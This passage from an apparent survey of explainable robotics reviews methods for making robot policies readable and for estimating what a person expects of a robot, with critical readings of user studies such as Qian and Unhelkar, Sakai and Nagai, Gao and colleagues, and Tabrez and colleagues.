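Most of this work uses simulated agents, but Qian and Unhelkar (2024), in *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans*, used a real robot, a single-armed Stretch that sorts blocks from six places on a table into two bins. It picks up tall blocks before small ones, and red before green within each size. It puts tall blocks in one bin and small ones in the other. These few rules cover about 80,000 states.

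Their system, AI Teacher, chooses some of the examples. It assumes the person is considering 32 possible policies, such as "green before red", and selects the examples that most strengthen belief in the true one. (Choudhury and colleagues point out that this works only if the true policy is on the list, and that a longer list takes more computation.) People can also set up their own situations and see what the robot does. They can test whatever they are unsure about, so the examples are tailored to them without any estimate of their beliefs.

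All 24 participants could learn from an animated version of the robot, and part of the comparison was whether they could also use the physical robot. The test had 15 questions about ordinary situations and 15 about situations the robot's designers had not planned for, such as two objects in one place, unknown objects or different lighting.

| | Animation only | Animation and physical robot |
|---|---|---|
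| Ordinary situations | 97% | 100% |
| Unplanned situations | 75% | 81% |
| Examples seen | 47 animated | 54 animated, 10 physical |
| Learning time | 3.4 minutes | 13.5 minutes |

Both groups had almost perfect scores in ordinary situations after seeing less than 0.1% of the states. But the rules were simple and everyone learned from examples before the test, so the study doesn't show how much the choice of examples contributed. The groups' scores in unplanned situations did not differ significantly ($p = 0.20$), even though the second group spent about four times as long learning. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people could guess from the animation alone that the robot would ignore unknown objects.

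A readable policy isn't always enough to predict what the robot will do, because the robot acts on $\hat{s}$, an estimate of the true state $s$ that it computes from its camera images. A person can know exactly what the robot does in every $\hat{s}$ without knowing whether it will mistake a green packet of chewing gum for a green block. In the unplanned situations, one participant tested this, and another put a shoe on the table. People can't test such cases in an animation, since it contains only objects that someone has programmed into it.

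### What a readable policy leaves out

Putting a policy in a readable form, like reciting it, leaves out the reasons behind it. Sakai and Nagai object that if someone asks for a reason, the robot can add only that the action should maximise its reward.

A perfectly readable policy for the Fetch robot might include the rule "if the arm is extended, tuck it before moving". Someone who reads this can predict the tuck, but they may well think it's pointless, because the rule doesn't explain that the robot might topple over otherwise. They also can't tell what Fetch would do in a different task, because a new goal means a new policy. But a person who has learned that moving requires a tucked arm can apply this to any task that involves moving.

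The objection is weaker when the conditions in the policy are also the reasons. "I go to the pantry when there is no cold can in the refrigerator" literally states only when the robot goes, but nearly everyone will infer why. Examples can also convey reasons to viewers who infer goals, as some of Lage and colleagues' participants did. In both cases the person infers the reason and may be wrong. One participant in the study by Admoni and colleagues praised the written summary because it "explains why" the agent turned at odd moments. But the language model was given only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave was also an inference.

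A readable copy may also differ from the policy that controls the robot. If a tree agrees with the network in 95% of states and the disagreements are independent, the two will agree at every step of a 50-step task only about 8% of the time. The disagreements may also be concentrated in unusual states, which barely affect the average but are where people are most likely to want an explanation. Using the tree itself to control the robot removes the problem, as long as a tree can do the job well enough. Recorded examples can't differ from the policy in this way, although viewers may be wrong about what happens between them.

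All three approaches get harder with vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. A tree that branches on individual pixels would be meaningless to a person, so something first has to translate the images into facts. Bastani and colleagues avoided this step by giving their tree the position of the ball, and Admoni and colleagues used a simulator whose state a simple program could describe. Admoni and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could describe real scenes, but then a mistake in a description would look like a fact about the policy. Many of these robots also learn by imitating people and have no action values from which to calculate importance. For networks without these values, VIPER can use the logarithm of the probability the network gives each action. This is only a partial substitute, because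 it measures how likely the network is to choose an action rather than how much the outcome depends on that choice.

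## How can the robot find out what the person expects?

Model reconciliation corrects the person's model of the robot, $M^R_h$, and the methods for learned policies start from an action or outcome that the person expected. The model and the expectation exist only in the person's head, so the robot has to estimate them. This is probably the weakest part of the approach, because the explanation depends on estimates that the robot cannot check directly.

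With Fetch, for example, the arm rule (moving requires a tucked arm) is enough for someone who knows nothing about Fetch's requirements, but someone who already knows the torso rule also needs to hear about the tuck effect. A robot that mistakes the second person for the first will leave out the tuck effect.

Watching the person helps less than one might think. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people's own behaviour gives information about $M^H$, the model they would use to do the task themselves, and that $M^R_h$ is generally different. Someone who always gets cold drinks from the refrigerator evidently believes there are some in it, but this doesn't show whether they think the robot can handle ice. (Inferring a teammate's model from their actions makes more sense when robot and person can do the same task.)

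According to *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, model reconciliation usually assumes that the robot has access to an approximate human model, that the robot's own model is correct, and that actions have predictable outcomes. Researchers have tried at least five ways to relax the first assumption.

### Keeping several possible models

A robot may know most of what a person believes and be unsure about a few statements. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (2018), look for explanations that work despite this uncertainty. The method, which Sreedharan and colleagues describe in more detail in their book, gives each uncertain statement $f$ a probability $p(f)$ of being in the person's model. With $k$ uncertain statements there are $2^k$ possible models,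 and the probability of a particular one, $M_i$, is

$$P(M_i) = \prod_{f \in M_i} p(f) \prod_{f \notin M_i} \left(1 - p(f)\right),$$

where both products run over the uncertain statements only. The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it makes the robot's plan optimal. An explanation with a robustness of 1 works whichever model the person has, and is called conformant.

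Suppose the robot doesn't know which of the three statements about Fetch the person already knows: the arm rule, the torso rule or the tuck effect. The eight possible models are the eight rows of the earlier table. Explaining the arm rule alone fails for anyone who knows the torso rule but not the tuck effect. If the person has a 50% chance of knowing each statement, this explanation has a robustness of 0.75. If the chance is 10%, its robustness is 0.91, and the robot might reasonably settle for it.

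A conformant explanation needs two statements, the tuck effect and either of the rules. The same pairs formed the monotonic explanations, because the two requirements are equivalent when every difference is uncertain. A conformant explanation has to hold whatever the person might already know, which in this case is the same as the monotonic requirement that it hold whatever they learn later.

The robot doesn't have to test all $2^k$ models. It is enough to test the two extremes:

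- $M_{max}$, in which acting is as easy as possible. It contains every uncertain helpful effect and no uncertain precondition.
- $M_{min}$, in which acting is as hard as possible. It contains every uncertain precondition and no uncertain helpful effect.

If no plan is better than the robot's plan in $M_{max}$, no plan is better in any of the models. If the robot's plan works in $M_{min}$, it works in all of them. For Fetch, $M_{max}$ contains only the tuck effect, and $M_{min}$ contains only the two rules. Adding the arm rule and the tuck effect to both makes the plan optimal in $M_{max}$ and workable in $M_{min}$, so the pair passes both tests. Only the test in $M_{max}$ requires an optimal planner.

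But conformant explanations often include things the person already knows. In a search-and-rescue example with 16 possible models, the commander already knew one of the explanation's three statements, that the robot needs its hands to clear rubble. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that this can be annoying and may reduce trust. They propose making the search prioritise corrections the robot is sure the person needs or, where that isn't possible, having the robot ask before explaining.

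Fetch could ask, "Do you think I have to lower my torso before I move?" If the person says no, Fetch needs to explain only the arm rule, and if they say yes, only the tuck effect. The question cuts the explanation from two statements to one, though the whole exchange is no shorter.

Other questions are riskier. In the rescue example, the robot asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. If she does, the robot has nothing left to explain, but if she doesn't, it still has to give the full explanation. A search that counts the cost of both answers in full would never select this question. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore score a question by adding the lower of the two answers' costs to $\gamma$ times the higher one, so a lower $\gamma$ makes the robot more likely to ask risky questions.

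Few people could answer a question about preconditions and effects in those terms. Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020), in *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, have the robot set small planning tasks instead. They imagine a company that replaces its old robot with a Fetch, while a worker keeps the beliefs that were right for the old one and could damage the new one. To find out what the worker thinks, the robot asks how to get from room A to room B. Grover and colleagues list four possible answers:

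- just move (the worker knows neither rule);
- crouch and move (only the torso rule);
- tuck and move (only the arm rule);
- crouch, tuck and move (both rules).

The example doesn't quite work as printed, because tucking also lowers the torso in the paper's model. A worker who knows both rules and plans well would therefore answer "tuck and move", the same as one who knows only the arm rule. A better question for the torso rule would start with the arm already tucked and the torso raised. A worker who knows the rule would then have to lower the torso before moving, while one who doesn't could just move.

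Grover and colleagues give a general method for finding out whether a person thinks action $a$ requires fact $p$. The robot sets a task that starts with $p$ false and cannot be done without $a$. If nothing can make $p$ true, the person only has to say whether the task can be done. A yes means that $p$ isn't a precondition of $a$ in the person's model. The robot needs at most one question per uncertain statement, and it can prepare the questions in advance. But the method assumes that the person plans optimally and that their true model is among the candidate models, and Grover and colleagues evaluated it on planning problems.

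Beliefs can also be a matter of degree. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* gives each statement $\phi_i$ in the person's model a weight $w_i$, and the probability of a possible world $\omega$ is

$$P(\omega) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\sum_{i:\ \phi_i \text{ true in } \omega} w_i\Big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the only statement is "there is a cold can in the refrigerator", a weight of 2 gives it a probability of 0.88. The robot then looks for an explanation that makes the point at issue more probable and is unlikely to conflict with the person's other beliefs. This drops the all-or-nothing test of whether the person will accept the plan, but somebody still has to supply the weights.

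A robot with no estimate of the person's model can assume that it is a copy of the robot's own model with some facts missing. Sreedharan and colleagues note that every plan that works in the robot's model also works in such a copy, so the robot only has to show what is wrong with the alternative the person suggests. The extreme case is an empty model, in which every plan seems possible. The assumption is wrong when the person has false beliefs as well as gaps. Someone who thinks that Fetch cannot tuck its arm while carrying a block will doubt the robot's own plan, and will have to ask about that step separately.

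### Inferring the model from a question

When someone tells a robot "you should take the key here", they reveal something about where they think the key is. *Estimation of User's World Model Using Graph2vec* (Sakai and Nagai, 2023) turns such remarks into directions in a space of possible worlds. Its agent moves around a grid, picks up a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. The positions of the key and the door vary, and the person may be wrong about either.

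1. The agent learns a policy in each of many worlds. As it explores, it draws a graph that links every state to the states it can reach in one step.
2. Graph2vec, a method adapted from one for comparing documents, turns each graph into a list of 16 numbers, the vector $v_i$. Worlds whose graphs have similar parts get similar vectors.
3. When the person says that action $a$ is right in state $s$, the robot averages the vectors of the worlds where its policy would take $a$ there, and subtracts the average of those where it wouldn't.
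4. Starting from its own world, it looks for other worlds that lie in this direction and not too far away.

If $P_i(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy for world $i$ takes $a$ in $s$, the direction in step 3 is

$$v_{query} = \frac{\sum_i v_i\, P_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_i P_i(a \mid s)} - \frac{\sum_i v_i\, \left(1 - P_i(a \mid s)\right)}{\sum_i \left(1 - P_i(a \mid s)\right)}.$$

The score of world $i$, given the robot's own world $v_{obs}$ and one direction for each remark $j$, is

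$$S_i = \sum_j \cos\left(v_{query}^j,\ v_i - v_{obs}\right) - \lambda\, \lVert v_i - v_{obs} \rVert.$$

The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same. The last term favours nearby worlds, because a robot and a person looking at the same room probably agree about most of it.

In the ranking test, the best candidate was the world that made the remark true with the smallest change, for example by moving the key and leaving the door alone. It came first in 35 of 100 trials and in the top three in 60, compared with 6 and 11 under random ordering. Its mean rank was 7.1, against 23.1 at random. So one remark narrows down the candidates considerably but usually isn't enough to identify the best one.

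Sakai and Nagai then tested a series of remarks, with one program as the explainer and another as the person. The explainer guessed the simulated person's world and showed the best actions for that world. If an action differed from the one the simulated person would take, the simulated person objected and named its own choice, and the explainer revised its guess. The explainer needed 5.5 revisions on average to find the right world. Picking at random among the worlds that fitted all the objections took 20.7. A random choice that also took account of every action the simulated person had accepted before objecting took 8.7, even though it used more information than the explainer did.

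When the two worlds had either the key or the door in the same place, the average fell to 3.9 revisions, or 5.75 without the distance term. Accounting for the kind of mistake the person tends to make also helped in one test, cutting the number of revisions from 6.4 to 5.3, but in another the gain wasn't significant. The robot can also put the difference into words, such as "you think the key is further left". It chose a correct phrase from a list of eight in 88% of cases after training on 1,000 labelled pairs of worlds, and in 60% after training on 50.

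The method needs a large library of worlds in which the agent has already trained, 300 in this case. Accuracy held up fairly well when the robot calculated directions from only 100 of them, but with 50 the best candidate came first in just 9 trials out of 100. A real kitchen can differ from a person's picture of it in far more ways than the positions of two objects. Sakai and Nagai also assume that robot and person use the same states and have the same goal, so the method can't detect when someone disagrees with the robot's goal. A real person might also ask a vague question, or object to an action for a reason unrelated to the layout.

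### Finding the correction through dialogue

The robot can also start explaining without an estimate and let the person's replies guide it. Dung and Son (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, treat this as a dialogue in which the robot proposes a plan with a set of corrections, and the person can reply in four ways:

- accept the plan;
- point out corrections that their model doesn't need;
- say that the plan won't work, and name the action and the fact that cause the problem;
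- give a shorter plan.

In their example, block A is on top of block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The robot's plan is to take A off, put it down, pick up B and put it on A. The person thinks B can go straight onto A, as long as nothing is on top of A. The robot replies that it has to be holding B first. The person suggests picking up B and putting it on A, and the robot replies that it can't pick up a block that has another on top of it. The person then accepts the plan.

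The person's model still mistakenly allows the robot to take one block off another when it isn't on it. The dialogue ends anyway, because this mistake doesn't change the length of the best plan in this task. In another task, with three blocks, the robot can discover the mistake only after it leads the person to suggest an impossible plan.

The robot tries small sets of corrections first and remembers which ones the person has said they don't need. It often has to guess which correction is needed. If a person's plan is impossible because block B isn't clear, they may not know that the action requires a clear block, or they may wrongly believe that an earlier action cleared it. The robot can propose only one of these corrections at a time, and a wrong guess adds another round.

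Dung and Son tested this on 12 problems from BlocksWorld, Logistics and Rover, the domains used for the original search. They changed the person's model in six ways, for example by removing preconditions or whole actions. Every dialogue ended in agreement after one to seven rounds, and the explanations matched those from systems that knew the person's model from the start. The number of rounds depended little on the length of the explanation. One explanation, for a Rover problem, had 41 parts but took only three rounds. Planning took most of the computing time, which ranged from a few seconds to more than an hour.

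Seven rounds might be tolerable for a person, but the replies are hard to give. After each correction, the person has to work out the best plan in their updated model, or say exactly which fact is missing at which step. The "person" in these tests was a program that did this perfectly, told the truth and never misunderstood anything. Real people could probably manage the fourth kind of reply, which only means saying what they would have done instead, but the third kind seems much harder.

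### Predicting which steps will puzzle people

In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), Sreedharan, Olmo Hernandez and colleagues collect examples of which steps people find puzzling, and train a program to predict which steps will puzzle new users. They don't try to reconstruct the person's model.

In one example, a robot carrying boxes in a warehouse sometimes makes a detour to a station, where it recharges its battery and has to take fragile boxes for inspection. A new employee doesn't understand the detour. Asking them to point to the puzzling step isn't enough. If the robot is there to recharge and says so, an employee who thinks the battery is full will still be confused.

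The robot has a list of messages $\Psi$, each of which gives one fact about its model. A function $L$ predicts whether a person who has received the messages $m$ will find a step understandable (1) or not (0). To explain a sequence of steps, the robot chooses the messages that minimise

$$C(m) + \alpha \sum_{i} \left(1 - L(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, m)\right), \qquad m \subseteq \Psi,$$

where $C(m)$ is the cost of giving the messages and $\alpha$ says how bad it is to leave a step unexplained. This resembles the original search for corrections, except that a prediction about people replaces the test of whether the plan is optimal.

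Sreedharan and colleagues first tried this with simulated users in three small grid tasks. In each test, they created a user's model by randomly changing three facts about the environment. A decision tree easily learned to predict the labels, which shows that the effect of messages can be learned when one consistent planner supplies the labels.

They then recruited 45 people online. To give everyone a similar starting model, they explained the basics and tested participants on them. Participants watched eight runs of the robot carrying a fragile box with a full battery, and received a new message before every run except the first. The researchers dropped seven people who found nothing puzzling in the first run, and trained a decision tree on the labels from the other 38.

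The tree scored 0.935 in cross-validation, but a program that always predicted "understandable" might have scored about as well. In the one test set for which the paper gives the proportion, only about 7% of the labels marked a step as puzzling, so such a program would have been right about 93% of the time. The paper also reports precision and recall of 0.96, without specifying which label they refer to. If they refer to the understandable steps, which would fit the overall score, the tree found only about half of the puzzling ones.

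The tree predicted that people would accept the detour after hearing only that fragile boxes need inspection at the station. They could work out that this box must be fragile. Under the formal definition, a complete explanation would have stated both facts, so learning from people's reactions can lead to shorter explanations than the definition allows. The tree also predicted that nobody would be puzzled when the robot slipped, perhaps because slipping didn't take it off its path.

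With this method, the person who gets the explanation has very little to do, because earlier users have already done the labelling. However, the new user has to resemble those earlier users. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting users into types and working out a new user's type from their first few reactions. Their study couldn't test this because they deliberately gave everyone the same background. The labels are also specific to one task, so a warehouse with a different layout would probably need new ones.

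### Remembering what the person has been told

A robot that works with the same people for months can keep a record of what it has explained to them. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, do this with language models. After each explanation, one model lists what the user should have learned, such as "the robot cannot reach all objects on the table". The system stores these notes with the date. When the user asks another question, it retrieves the related notes and estimates the chance that the user still remembers each one,

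$$P = e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $t$ is the time since the explanation and $\lambda$ is the rate of forgetting. With a made-up rate of 0.02 per day, the chance is 87% after a week and 55% after a month. The more likely the user is to remember, the shorter the new explanation.

Finding the right notes in the robot's memory is difficult. Gebellí and colleagues compared three queries for searching it: the user's question, the robot's record of recent events, and a draft of the full explanation, which a second step then shortens. The question is a poor guide because the answer to "Why didn't you pick the apple?" could be that the apple was out of reach or that the robot didn't see it, whereas a draft explanation includes the actual cause.

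The designs were tested on simulated conversations with a kitchen robot and a hospital patrol robot. A good system should shorten explanations of familiar topics but not of new ones. The table shows how much shorter the explanations were than the full versions, which averaged 509 characters. All three searches use the same medium threshold for how closely a note has to match.

| How the system used its memory | Known topic, after a week | New topic, after a week | Known topic, after a month | New topic, after a month |
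|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes, no search | 66% | 65% | 60% | 54% |
| Search with the question | 35% | 32% | 29% | 25% |
| Search with recent events | 46% | 26% | 40% | 21% |
| Search with a draft explanation | 39% | 2.5% | 26% | 4% |

Only the draft explanation separates the two kinds of topic well. It still retrieved only about half of the relevant notes, so the robot will sometimes repeat itself, but this seems better than withholding something the user has never heard.

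Gebellí and colleagues checked a tenth of the explanations by hand and found them truthful, but they left a study with users for later. Length is also a crude measure, because an explanation that is 39% shorter may leave out something the user needed. The memory records what the robot said, which may differ from what the user understood. It also starts empty, so it lacks the beliefs a person brings to their first meeting with the robot, which are likely to cause many of the early surprises. The memory could work well alongside a method that finds out these beliefs, such as the one in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*.

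### How much each method asks of the person

| Method | What robot and person must share | What the person has to do | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate models (Sreedharan and colleagues; Grover and colleagues) | Facts and actions, with the person's true model among the candidates | Nothing, or answer a few questions | Planning problems |
| Inference from questions (Sakai and Nagai) | States and goal | Say which action they expected, possibly several times | Simulated agents |
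| Dialogue (Dung and Son) | Vocabulary for facts and actions | Plan again and reply in detail each round | A program |
| Learned labels (Sreedharan and colleagues, 2019) | Some vocabulary, and a similar background to earlier users | Nothing, once others have labelled the steps | Simulated users and 38 people |
| Memory (Gebellí and colleagues) | Ordinary language | Ask questions as usual | Simulated conversations |

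The methods that ask least of the person rely most on assumptions about them. A conformant explanation requires no answers but may be long, and learned labels require none from a new user who is typical. The dialogue makes the fewest assumptions about what the person believes and asks the most of them. A sensible robot might begin with a cheap guess and ask a question only when the possible models call for different explanations. (If it only wants to avoid surprising people, it may need no more than a set of next actions they would expect.)

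In these tests, only one of the five methods used data from people. That study measured whether a program could predict the labels people gave, not whether the chosen explanations helped them. It is therefore unclear how often any of these estimates would be right about a real person.

### What people infer from watching a robot learn

Most of these methods describe the person's model as a set of facts about the environment. People who watch a learning robot seem to form a richer picture. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, first interviewed nine people as they watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake. They then gave 34 others videos of two simulated robots at an early, middle and late stage of learning. One robot cleaned a room without breaking the furniture, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table. (The 816 answers from this second study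 are probably the same 816 statements that *Grounding Insight* analysed.)

The answers fell into four themes: what the robot wants, what it knows, how it decides and how it learns. Participants' estimates of how much each robot had learned rose as it improved, but many of their ideas about how the robots worked were wrong. The cleaning robot used a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores a value for each action in each state and doesn't plan ahead. Yet one participant said it had divided the room into four quadrants, and others described it as calculating a path.

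People also thought the robots had goals that weren't in their rewards. One person in the interviews thought the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward didn't include safety. In the larger study, the researchers described the rewards to participants beforehand, but some still thought the medication robot was trying to place the box safely for the patient, when its reward depended only on distance and delivery.

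Estimating $M^R_h$ may not be enough for the robot to predict what a person expects, because expectations also depend on what the person thinks the robot cares about and how they think it plans. If someone thinks the robot cares about safety, they will expect it to take a wide path around a vase, and correcting their map won't change that. Someone who thinks the robot plans ahead will find its trial and error strange even if everything they believe about the room is correct. Sakai and Nagai's original definition treats these beliefs as part of the person's idea of how the robot plans, and holds that idea fixed. Learned labels could pick up the effects of such beliefs, since they record surprise whatever its cause, but the robot would still need a message that addresses the beliefs themselves.

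Hilpert and colleagues may have encouraged some of these answers, because the interviewers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain" and the questionnaire had direct questions about the robot's goals and knowledge. The sample was small and about three-quarters male. In the interviews, participants who watched the learning process in short clips made about three times as many statements as those who watched it in full-length videos, a difference that could still be useful to anyone who wants to find out what people expect.

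## What is explained when robot and person can do the same task?

A person's behaviour mainly shows their own task model, $M^H$, but the robot needs the person's model of the robot, $M^R_h$. Sakai and Nagai simplify this problem by assuming that the person and the robot can do the same task and have the same physical and computational abilities. If the person also sees the robot as an equal, they will expect it to do what they would do in its place, so the robot can use $M^H$ as a substitute for $M^R_h$.

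Under this assumption, the readable versions of the two policies should match. The same planning procedure $\mathbb{A}$ with the same constraint $\tau$ should turn the same model into the same policy, so

$$\mathbb{A}(M^R, \tau) \neq \mathbb{A}(M^H, \tau) \quad \text{implies} \quad M^R \neq M^H.$$

If differences in body or planning cannot account for a mismatch between the robot and the person, the likely cause is something that only one of them knows, such as whether there is a cold can in the refrigerator. The robot then has to explain only that difference in knowledge.

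The assumption also gives the robot much more evidence. Sakai and Nagai note that it is harder for a robot to estimate what a person expects of it than how the person would act. A robot can watch someone fetch drinks every day, but it may learn what the person expects of it only when the person is surprised.

A person's own behaviour is good evidence of what they expect from the robot only if they see the robot as an equal. For example, someone who has just watched the robot look inside the refrigerator will expect it to act on what it saw, so their own trip to the refrigerator would be poor evidence of where they expect the robot to go.

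### What one action reveals

Suppose a robot and a person both carry boxes in a warehouse, where fragile boxes have to go to an inspection station before they go on a shelf. The robot starts with a probability of 0.7 that its teammate knows this rule. It then sees them take a fragile box straight to the shelf. Someone who knows the rule would do this with a probability of 0.1, and someone who doesn't would do it with a probability of 0.8. By Bayes' rule,

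$$P(\text{doesn't know} \mid \text{action}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.24}{0.31} \approx 0.77.$$

One action raised the probability that the teammate doesn't know the rule from 0.30 to 0.77. A second would raise it to 0.96 if the two actions were independent. They may not be, since a person who skips the station because they are in a hurry will probably skip it again.

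The result depends heavily on how careful the person is. If people who know the rule ignore it 40% of the time, the same action raises the probability only to 0.46. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that, in general, nobody can infer a person's reward function from their behaviour without assuming something about how they plan, and that watching them do more tasks does not necessarily help. Equal computational ability is one such assumption, because it lets the robot use its own planner as a model of the person's.

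### A cooking robot that models its teammate

*Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2020) applies this kind of inference while a person and a robot cook together. In one example, they are making a salad, and the robot is cutting lettuce. The robot expects the person to fetch the plate, but the person expects the robot to fetch it and takes more lettuce out of the basket.

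The robot represents the task as an And-Or graph. An And node is a task with several parts that the team has to complete, such as preparing the lettuce. At an Or node, the team picks one of several alternatives. The lowest nodes are single actions with their preconditions and effects. Choosing one alternative at every Or node produces a parse graph, which is a complete plan for both teammates. Gao and colleagues use parse graphs to represent what each teammate has in mind, including what they think the other should be doing.

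The robot then repeats four steps:

1. It divides the remaining sub-tasks so that the team finishes as early as possible. This gives the robot's own parse graph.
2. It simulates how the person would move if they had a particular plan in mind, and compares this with how they are actually moving.
3. It updates the probability of each plan.
4. If the probability that the person has the same plan as the robot falls below a threshold, it gives an explanation.

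For a candidate plan $g$, the update in step 3 is

$$P_{t+1}(g) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-d(g)/T}\, \lambda^{n(g)}\, P_t(g),$$

where $d(g)$ is the difference between the simulated and the actual movement, $T$ is a constant, $n(g)$ is the number of times the robot has explained $g$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant $\lambda$ is greater than 1, so a plan becomes more probable once the robot has explained it.

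Suppose "fetch the plate" and "take more lettuce" start out equally likely, the differences are 2 and 0.5 respectively, and $T = 1$. The probability that the person means to fetch the plate falls to 0.18. If the robot has already explained that plan once and $\lambda = 2$, it falls only to 0.31. As printed, the formula applies the factor from $\lambda$ at every step. After three explanations, that factor would be 8, enough to outweigh the evidence in this example, and the robot would assign a higher and higher probability to the person having understood, even as they went on taking lettuce.

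A person who departs from the robot's plan may have a different goal, may be taking the wrong action for the right goal, or may not know an action's preconditions or effects. Gao and colleagues consider these causes too hard to tell apart, so the robot's explanation addresses all of them. It states both teammates' current goals and actions, and shows pictures of the kitchen before and after an action. This is closer to stating the plan than to correcting a particular belief, although the pictures convey part of the robot's model. If the person still does something else, the robot replans to fit what they are doing.

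The researchers tested this in a video game where a person and a robot make apple juice, which takes the person at least 62 actions. Each team had to fill two orders. The researchers recruited 29 people and analysed data from 27. Ten received explanations based on the model of their plans, another ten received an explanation whenever they had done nothing for 9.3 seconds, and the other seven received none.

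People who received the model-based explanations found the robot more helpful and the teamwork more efficient (overall $p = 0.019$ and $0.029$). The evidence that they worked faster is much weaker. For the first order, the overall test was not significant ($p = 0.152$). Gao and colleagues still count their hypothesis as confirmed, because a Tukey test, which corrects for multiple comparisons, gave $p = 0.044$ against the group without explanations. But a Tukey test on the same data can't give a value below 0.1 when the overall result is 0.152, so one of these figures is probably wrong. For the second order, the groups' times showed no sign of a difference ($p = 0.658$), perhaps because everyone had learned the task by then.

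The researchers also dropped two people from the group without explanations because they got lost and never finished. This made that group's results look better than they were, so the study may have missed a real benefit of explanations.

### Finding the missing part of a reward

Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, have the robot look for the part of the task's reward function that the person doesn't know. They assume that the person plans well, so a bad move means that the person is missing some of this information. For example, an agent on a grid can earn 10 points in one corner or 100 in another. If it heads for the 10 points, it probably doesn't know about the 100.

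Their method is called RARE (Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation). The robot knows the full reward function, which consists of several parts, and it works as follows:

1. For each combination of parts that the person might know, train a policy. With $n$ parts there are $2^n$ combinations.
2. Calculate how probable the person's actions would be under each policy, using a hidden Markov model (a model of a sequence whose underlying states an observer can't see directly).
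3. Simulate what will happen if the person continues with the reward function that best fits their actions.
4. Add each missing part in turn, simulate again, and select the part that improves the result most.
5. Tell the person that their action will make the task fail, where it will fail and which part of the reward is the reason.

A separate planner decides whether correcting the person is worth the interruption.

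To compare the candidate reward functions $R_i$, Tabrez and colleagues propose the weights

$$\frac{e^{P(\text{actions} \mid R_i)}}{\sum_j e^{P(\text{actions} \mid R_j)}}.$$

They want these weights to be proportional to the probabilities, but the formula doesn't do this. If the actions have a probability of 0.8 under one reward function and 0.1 under another, proportional weights would be 89% and 11%, but the formula gives 67% and 33%. For a long series of actions, all the probabilities are close to zero, so the weights would be almost equal. An implementation would have to rescale the probabilities first.

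In the user study, 26 people played a colour version of Sudoku with Sawyer, a one-armed robot. The person and the robot worked at the same time on a six-by-six board, each filling the three rows nearest to them with coloured blocks. No colour could appear twice in the same row or touch itself, even diagonally. After choosing a block, the person had to solve a multiplication problem before placing it, which gave the robot time to object. When a participant was about to make the puzzle unsolvable, the robot warned them that the move would lead to failure. Ten people received only this warning, while another ten were also told which rule they would end up breaking. The other six made no such mistakes, so the robot never interrupted them.

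| | Warning only | Warning and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Games that ended in failure | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Tabrez and colleagues had not predicted this difference and don't report a significance test for it, but Fisher's exact test on these counts gives $p = 0.02$. Several people who received only a warning wrote that they hadn't trusted it because the robot gave no reason. Participants also rated the robot as more helpful when it gave reasons than when it only warned them ($p < 0.009$), but not as significantly more intelligent ($p = 0.225$) or more sociable.

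This is good evidence that reasons make people take a warning seriously. It is weaker evidence that the robot had found a missing part of anyone's reward function, because all participants had learned both rules and done short test puzzles on them before the game. Most had probably failed to see where a move would lead several blocks later. One participant said the robot had taught them to think moves ahead. The robot had trained on every possible solution to the board, which gave it a computational advantage over the person, and the explanation may have helped by making up for that.

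RARE also considers only the parts of the reward that the person is missing, so it can't detect when they believe in a rule that doesn't exist. In a shorter paper, *Improving Human-Robot Interaction through Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Tabrez and Hayes point out that RARE explains why the person's behaviour is suboptimal but doesn't make the robot's own policy understandable. For example, RARE couldn't explain why Sawyer placed one of its own blocks in a particular spot.

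### Making the corrections shorter

RARE quickly becomes too slow as the number of reward parts grows. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, describe a successor called SPEAR, which corrects a whole region of the environment with a short phrase. They imagine a building on fire. The robot estimates which exits a person knows about by watching where they go, and simulates their likely route to find the dangerous places on it. It then looks for the cheapest set of phrases that covers those places without also covering the route the person should take:

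$$\min_x \; \sum_j c_j x_j + L \sum_k \sum_j v_{kj} x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if the robot uses phrase $j$ and 0 if not, and $c_j$ is the cost of the phrase, such as its length. The value $v_{kj}$ is 1 if phrase $j$ covers step $k$ of the desired route, and $L$ is a large penalty for discouraging the person from taking that route. The robot must choose phrases that cover every dangerous place.

The phrases can be imprecise. If only two spots in the central hallway are on fire, "the center hallway is on fire" still sends the person the right way. Allowing imprecision saves a lot of computing time. According to the paper, the older method of Hayes and Shah, which needs an exact description, takes 60 to 120 seconds with 10 phrases to choose from, while SPEAR takes less than 50 seconds with nearly 10,000 phrases in the easier cases.

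The building fires were simulations, and a program acted as the evacuee. In a demonstration with physical robots, one robot watched another clear rubbish off a table. When the second robot reached for an energy drink, the first told it that putting the drink in the bin had a bad reward, and the second changed its policy. A person given the same message might reply that they had finished with the drink and wanted to throw it away.

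### Two routes that are equally good

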